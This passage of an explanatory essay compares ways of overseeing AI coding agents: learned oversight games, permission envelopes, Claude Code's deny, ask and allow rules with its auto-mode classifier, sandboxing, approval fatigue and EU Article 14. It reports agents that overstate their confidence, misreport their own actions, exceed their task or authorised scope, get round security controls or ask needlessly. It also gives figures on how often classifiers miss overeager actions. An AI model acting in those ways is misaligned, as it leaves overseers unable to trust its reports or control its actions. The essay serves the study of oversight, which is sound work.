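The average reward on the test scenarios rose from about −20 to +8.4. In the smart-lock scenario, Overman and Bayati put the expected reward of selective supervision at about +21, compared with −32 for never asking and −18 for always asking. The costs and outcomes they state give only 10.5 to 12.6 for selective supervision, which is still well above the other two.

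Before training, the models already asked or oversaw in about 85% of risky situations, because their instructions told them to do so when a task was ambiguous or risky. They also did so in 40 to 50% of safe situations, so training mainly taught them when asking or overseeing was unnecessary. This starting point is also far from the bad equilibrium. Overman and Bayati report ten "successful" runs but not how many failed, so it is unclear how often learning goes wrong even from this favorable start.

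No people took part in the experiment. A model played the human, and a step was safe by design whenever the agent asked and this model oversaw. The experiment therefore tests whether two learners can coordinate, not whether the overseer has good judgement. Earlier studies of people reviewing software found that good judgement is far from certain. The descriptions also gave strong hints. For example, at one risky point in the smart-lock scenario, the text stated that the user had given no end time for the guests' access.

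### Incentives compared with rules

| | Committed policy | Off-switch game | Oversight Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who moves first | Principal | Agent | Both move at once |
| What the human must know | Which actions to permit | Whether this plan is good | When to pay attention, and what is unsafe |
| What the agent must know | Its chance of success | How reliable it and the human are | Which situations call for asking |
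| What makes deferring hold | Enforcement | Doubt, and trust in the human's judgement | Shared rewards |

The shared reward in the Oversight Game needs a list of unsafe actions for every situation in training. Such a list is close to the inverse of a feasibility map, so the game may not require much less of the company than a map does. If the company had a list for every situation the agent would meet in use, it could block those actions without training the agent. Training is worthwhile when the company can label examples but not every situation the agent will meet, and the results on the 30 unseen scenarios suggest that the learned behaviour carries over to similar tasks.

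The company could also remove the bad equilibrium by moving first. Overman and Bayati have both sides choose at once because people cannot watch every step, but in most software a person receives the request before deciding whether to review it. If the company commits to reviewing every request, the agent in the smart-lock table asks, because its payoff is −6 if it asks and −32 if it doesn't. As with a raised approval threshold, only the company has to commit, though it must keep enough staff to review every request.

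If the coding agent wrongly becomes sure that a database change is safe, both games let it go ahead without asking. An enforced map that excludes database changes prevents this whatever the agent believes, but the protection depends on how well the map is drawn.

The company can also read a map before the agent starts work. The gridworld agent's choices could be printed in the same way, one for each square, but a language model's boundary exists only in how it responds, so the company has to find it by testing. Retraining the same model can move that boundary. Across the ten tool-use runs, which differed only in their random seeds, the agent asked in 0 to 19.3% of safe situations and in at least 97.9% of risky ones. A coding agent that asked 97.9% of the time would make about two in every hundred database changes without asking, and the company could not predict which ones.

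## Permission rules for software agents

A company that cannot accept two unapproved database changes in a hundred can take the decision to run commands away from the model. The model only proposes commands, and a separate program can run or block them. The company has to write down which commands that program should run, which it should block and which it should show to a person first.

### The four conditions of a delegation envelope

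In *Toward a Science of Intent*, published in April 2026, Maximiliano Armesto and Christophe Kolb set out what such rules have to cover. Their delegation envelope, mentioned earlier as a close relative of the feasibility map, contains every action that meets four conditions:

- *Semantic*: the action does what the request meant.
- *Evidentiary*: it relies only on sources that the principal accepts and that are recent enough.
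- *Procedural*: it follows the permitted method, with permitted tools and a way back if something goes wrong.
- *Institutional*: the agent has the authority to take it.

An action includes its content, who performs it, when, and with which tool. An agent may therefore be allowed to draft an email but not to send it.

Their main example is an employee who asks an agent to rebook a trip because a supplier has moved a meeting. The agent has to identify the trip and the new meeting time. It must work from the current booking, the current travel policy and flight availability less than 15 minutes old. It may act alone only on domestic trips in the same cabin, and only if the fare rises by no more than 200. With invented fares, the responses are:

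| Proposed change | Response |
|---|---|
| Domestic, same cabin, 120 dearer | Act: hold the fare and draft a notice |
| Domestic, same cabin, 195 dearer | Ask, because the increase is close to the cap |
| Domestic, same cabin, 260 dearer | Escalate |
| International | Escalate |

Even in the first case the agent only holds the fare, which it can release again. Buying the ticket needs approval.

Written rules can easily differ from what their author intended. The machine-readable version of this example tests only whether the increase is at most 200, so it would let the agent act at 195 without asking. A domestic trip in a different cabin at a similar fare meets neither the conditions for acting alone nor those for escalation, so only a general note that a new cabin needs approval covers it. Whoever writes such rules has to decide what the agent does when no specific rule applies.

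Often nobody can be sure that a condition holds. Armesto and Kolb therefore let the agent act if

Pr(all four conditions hold) ≥ α(R)

where R is the severity of the action and the required confidence α never falls as R rises. Suppose the agent is 97% sure of each condition. If the four are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.97⁴, or about 0.885. Even if they depend on one another, it must lie between 0.88 and 0.97. A company that requires 0.8 for holding a fare and 0.98 for buying a ticket would let the agent do the first and not the second.

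This number is the chance that the action is authorised, whereas the confidence report in Lovén and colleagues' model is the chance that the action succeeds. A coding agent can be certain that it is allowed to refactor the code and still have a 35% chance of failing. But if the agent estimates the chance of authorisation itself and training rewards it for going ahead, it has the same incentive to overstate its estimate.

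An agent may be allowed to take each step of a task but not all of them. For example, a company may let employees draft and approve payments, but forbid the same person to do both for the same payment. Similarly, a coding agent may be forbidden to approve a change it wrote. A feasibility map can capture such a rule only if its context includes what the agent has already done.

Armesto and Kolb propose tests but report no experiment. In these tests, a researcher would change one condition, for instance by making a source out of date, and check whether the agent still acts. The researcher would also reword the instructions without changing their meaning, because an envelope that changes with the wording gives little protection. Two of their proposed measures are useful for judging any permission system. The false-autonomy rate is the share of unauthorised actions that the agent carries out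 without escalating. The over-escalation rate is the share of episodes it escalates although it had permission to act.

### Learning how much authority to transfer

Armesto and Kolb's envelope changes only when someone revises the rules or new information about a condition arrives. Sun (2026), in *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)*, instead proposes a system that learns how much authority to transfer in each situation. A main agent, acting as the principal, gives subtasks to specialised agents and chooses a degree of authority between 0 and 1 each time. At 0 the specialised agent only makes a recommendation, and at 1 it acts without review. In between, the system blends the specialised agent's choice with a default. Blending makes sense for an investment portfolio, which can be 60% the agent's selection and 40% a standard mix. It is hard to see what a blend would mean for a database change, which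 either runs or doesn't.

Somebody has to supply a safe set, which lists the acceptable combinations of situation, agent and degree of authority, because the system does not learn what is safe. In Sun's hospital example, a degree of authority above 0.70 is unsafe for a severely ill patient, and so is any treatment that conflicts with a recorded allergy. In the financial example, the limit is 0.80 when the portfolio's value is swinging widely.

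Within these limits, two learning processes run one inside the other. The inner one chooses the agent and the degree of authority to minimise

λ × safety loss + (1 − λ) × efficiency loss

and must stay inside the safe set with a probability of at least, say, 95%. The safety loss is the share of decisions outside the safe set, and the efficiency loss is the cost of poor or unfinished work. The outer process learns the weight λ for each situation. Sun expects it to raise λ when the risk is high.

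This does not follow from the formula, because the outer process minimises the same weighted sum. Suppose the safety loss in a risky situation is 0.04 and the efficiency loss is 0.02. With λ at 0.5, the sum is 0.03. Lowering λ to 0.1 reduces it to 0.022 without any change in behaviour. The outer process therefore puts more weight on whichever loss is smaller, which here means less weight on safety. Sun also proves that a higher λ makes decisions at least as safe, but the proof assumes that a higher λ never increases the safety loss, which is nearly the same claim.

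The safe set is the reliable limit on the agent. In the proposed algorithm, the program caps the degree of authority at the maximum for the situation. A company that could list the maximum for each situation would already have most of a feasibility map.

Another proposal divides responsibility for an accident along a chain of agents. Sun's proof that the shares add up to 1 contains an error, because they actually add up to the first agent's degree of authority. If two agents each have a degree of authority of 0.5, each gets a share of 0.25, and the remaining 0.5 presumably stays with the main agent.

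The first version of the paper contains no test results. It describes planned tests on intensive-care records, share prices and pupils' exercises, and specifies which outcomes would count against the method. It twice states that training converged in practice, but provides no data to support this.

### Fixed stops and stops the agent chooses

Permission rules can make an agent pause in two ways, which *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) calls checkpoints and escalation. A checkpoint is a pause at a fixed step, regardless of how the agent judges its own work. In escalation, the agent decides to stop because it is unsure, the inputs conflict or the matter is outside its remit. Checkpoints don't rely on the agent's judgement of itself, but they interrupt people even when the agent is right. Escalation avoids those interruptions but does rely on that judgement, so it has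 all the problems of the approval gate.

Safin and Balta also separate an agent's autonomy from its agency, by which they mean what it can see and change. An agent that scans new legislation and writes summaries can run almost unattended because it can read outside sources but cannot change any official record. A supervisor still reads the summaries and watches for exceptions. As people check an agent's work less, fewer of them can correct its errors, so the agent should be able to do less damage. A manager's approval does not make an action, such as deleting a table, easier to undo.

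### Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, has three kinds of permission rules. A deny rule blocks a tool, an ask rule makes the program request confirmation, and an allow rule lets the tool run. According to Anthropic's documentation, the program checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first that matches, so a broad allow rule never overrides a specific deny rule.

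The program, not the model, enforces permission rules. If a user writes "never touch the production database" in the instructions, this influences what the model tries to do but doesn't change what the program lets it do.

A separate setting, the permission mode, governs actions the rules leave open. In manual mode, the program prompts a person for approval. In auto mode, according to Anthropic, a second model called the classifier checks each action and blocks anything irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Another mode skips permission prompts, but deny rules still apply. Anthropic also lists a few actions that no mode approves automatically, although users can switch off the prompt for dangerous deletion commands.

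The coding company might use these layers as follows:

| Layer | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deny rule | The company, in advance | Commands on the production database |
| Ask rule | An engineer, each time | Installing a new version of a dependency |
| Allow rule | The company, in advance | Running the tests |
| No rule, auto mode | The classifier | Everything else |

The company can specify which code repositories, storage and internet domains the classifier should treat as trusted. According to gu-log (2026), a blog that summarised the system at its launch in March, the classifier initially treats only the repository the agent is working in as trusted. It comes with more than 20 blocking rules and exceptions for routine steps, such as installing packages that the project already lists.

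The classifier resembles the separate critic that Lovén and colleagues proposed, but it gets less information. Pik (2026), writing for the security company Backslash, reports that the classifier receives the user's request and the proposed action but never the agent's reasoning. This prevents the agent from arguing for approval, but it also means the classifier can't take into account a good justification that is found only in that reasoning.

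Permission rules decide whether a command starts, while a sandbox limits what the command can reach once it is running. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, relies heavily on sandboxing. According to the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, published in February 2026, the agent works in an isolated environment, with no network access by default and with file edits restricted to the active workspace. A container enforces these limits in the cloud, and the operating system enforces them on a user's own computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability.

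Like the certified map described earlier, these layers depend only on what the company can observe, not on the agent's estimate of its chance of success. But the rules are applied by a program that can distinguish commands and files, not kinds of task. A refactoring and a formatting edit both change files, so a rule that permits one will usually permit the other, even though the agent fails at 35% of its refactorings and 2% of its formatting edits.

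This matters less if the company can discard a failed attempt. Suppose the agent refactors on a separate branch, a copy of the code that goes live only after it passes the tests. When an attempt fails, the tests reveal it, the company loses 0.05 through the delay, and an engineer does the job, which is worth 0.8. A failure then leaves the company with 0.75 instead of 0. By the formula of Lovén and Tarkoma, the break-even chance of success falls from 0.8 to

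(0.8 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75) = 0.2

and the agent should attempt every refactoring. The calculation assumes that the tests catch every failure. Where they do, rules about what an agent can undo make confidence reports much less important. A change to the live database offers no such second chance, so it belongs on the deny list.

### How often the classifier is wrong

A permission system can wrongly block an action or wrongly allow one, and the two error rates are calculated over different sets of actions. gu-log reproduces the figures Anthropic published in March 2026. The classifier's first stage is quick and strict, and its second stage rechecks what the first flagged.

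| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions: share wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions: share wrongly allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out: share wrongly allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action goes beyond what the user wanted. The 17% is the share of overeager actions that the classifier allowed (about nine of 52), not the share of all the agent's actions that are overeager. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

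The second stage removes most false alarms but more than doubles the share of overeager actions that get through. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how common such actions are. If one action in 1,000 is overeager, then over 10,000 actions the second stage prevents about 810 wrong blocks and lets through about one more overeager action. The company should accept this unless one such action does more harm than about 780 needless interruptions. Losing customer data might do that much harm, though a stray edit to a file doesn't. This is another reason to put the worst actions under a deny rule, which has no error rate of this kind for the commands it covers.

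In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a customer's team reports that roughly 10% of its sessions since mid-May 2026 included a blocked action. Anthropic treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful without being disruptive. The figure isn't enough to establish that, because it counts correct and mistaken blocks together. If the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, independently of one another, a session of 26 such actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm.

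Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its individual and team plans in August 2026. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the agent now works alone for longer stretches, and auto mode makes it more practical to leave newer models running for hours on large tasks. Business customers who use it submit about 25% more pull requests, which are packages of code changes offered for review. But these customers chose to adopt auto mode, so they may already have differed from other customers, and the number of pull requests doesn't measure their quality. Hours of uninterrupted work are also a poor measure of autonomy as defined by A, the share of tasks that the agent does alone. An agent that runs harmless tests all night still has a low A if it hands off every other task.

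### The people who approve

Anthropic's main argument for auto mode is that people are worse than it is at screening an agent's actions. Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, and an attentive person might approve just as many.

A direct comparison of human testers with the classifier provides better evidence. According to Anthropic data reported by Hyrax, a software site, the testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier's rate stayed level during a session, but the testers' rate fell from about 17% early on to about 5% after more than 50 prompts, a decline engineers call approval fatigue.

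Anthropic sells the system it tested. The block rate on dangerous commands is also not enough to judge a classifier, because one that refused everything would score 100%. The low false-alarm rate comes from the March test, which used different data. Still, these doubts cannot easily explain a gap as wide as the one between 13.6% and 89%.

If users pay less attention with each prompt, every added ask rule makes the others less effective. An engineer who has approved 50 harmless installations is less likely to stop a dangerous command. According to Hyrax, the same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before it starts work. The two percentages don't measure the same thing, since people often reject a plan because they want something else rather than because it is dangerous. But they suggest that people read one plan more carefully than dozens of separate commands.

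Approval also differs from a hand-off, because under an ask rule the agent still makes the database change once the engineer agrees, whereas under a committed policy she makes it herself. The chance of success under an ask rule therefore stays at 55% unless she spots a mistake. If she caught failing changes as rarely as the testers caught dangerous commands, the failure rate would fall only from 45% to 39%. If she made the change herself with a 90% chance of success, it would fall to 10%.

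Mitchell and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Safin and Balta, argued that risks to people rise steadily with an agent's autonomy and that semi-autonomous agents offer a better balance of risk and benefit. That advantage assumes meaningful human oversight, and the testers' results show that a stream of prompts may provide little of it.

The way people oversee agents can also change with experience. Anthropic's February 2026 study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. These users had moved from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in.

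Watching helps only if people notice what goes wrong. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts about AI agents from the discussion site Reddit. A language model searched them for cases in which an agent had departed from what its user expected, and found 6,623. Four kinds bear on permission rules:

| What the agent did | Share of reported failures |
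|---|---|
| Gave a false account of its own actions | 10.3% |
| Worked on things outside the task | 7.5% |
| Took a consequential step without asking | 4.2% |
| Asked although it should have gone ahead | 1.2% |

These figures are shares of complaints, not of tasks. People have more reason to write about a lost file than about a needless question. When the researchers later surveyed 73 experienced users, they found no relation between the number of complaints about a type of failure and the share of users who had encountered it.

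In that survey, conducted in July and August 2026, each participant rated five of 23 types of failure on scales from 1 to 5. The types they judged most serious were mostly those they expected to be hardest to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing. The average seriousness rating was 4.24 for an agent that gets round a security control and 1.93 for one that asks too often. Only 14 to 17 people rated each type, and about half of the ratings came from people who had never experienced that failure. People who had experienced it found it less serious and easier to notice. That may reflect familiarity, but people also can't report having experienced a failure they didn't notice.

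Mittal and colleagues also asked what participants would change in the long run. The most common answer, at 36% of the remedies, was to give the agent different instructions, which is the one remedy that Claude Code does not enforce. When the agent had overstepped its authority, participants did propose permissions. Across all types of failure, though, people who had only imagined a failure were more likely to propose new permissions, while people who had experienced one preferred better instructions and more checking by hand. One participant had started reading the changed code instead of trusting the agent's summary, a sensible habit given how many complaints concerned false accounts.

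Developers saw the same problem in their own tests in 2026. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with human oversight of high-risk systems, a category that includes software for hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. An ordinary company's coding agent would usually fall outside it. Developers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures have to match the risks, the context and the system's level of autonomy. The overseers must be able to:

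- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

Lovén and colleagues read the article as a mandate for helpful and calibrated agents with reduced autonomy, although it sets no standard for confidence reports. The duty to make output interpretable partly supports this reading. An overseer can't correctly interpret an inflated confidence figure, so a system that displays confidence figures arguably must not inflate them, but it need not display any. Article 15 requires developers to declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use, and an average could satisfy that requirement.

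The article also sets no general limit on how much a system may do alone. An agent that acted on every task could comply if a competent person watched it and could stop it in time. The one firm checkpoint is for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. On helpfulness, the article does not require the most rewarding action. An honest agent that kept its full autonomy by choosing safer, less ambitious actions would comply as well as one that handed off the difficult tasks.

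Article 14 is stricter about how well the overseer does the job, which the trilemma leaves out. A company that relied on approval prompts would struggle to call its oversight effective if its staff stopped only one in twenty dangerous commands.

As The National Law Review reported in July 2026, an amending law has postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

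More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI developers and government institutes, reached a wider but non-binding consensus after meeting in Singapore in May 2026. They recommend that an agent have only the permissions its current task requires, and that the controls for stopping it be kept out of its reach. They also recommend that people make decisions at points chosen by how risky an action is and how hard it is to undo. The contributors accept that nobody can approve every step of a long task, so they also count monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted review as oversight.

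Permission rules would let a company relax its approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. The company would need to record the quality of the agent's work before reviewers correct it, since corrections can hide a decline. It would also need a separate record for each kind of task, because a thousand successful formatting edits don't show that the agent can change a database.
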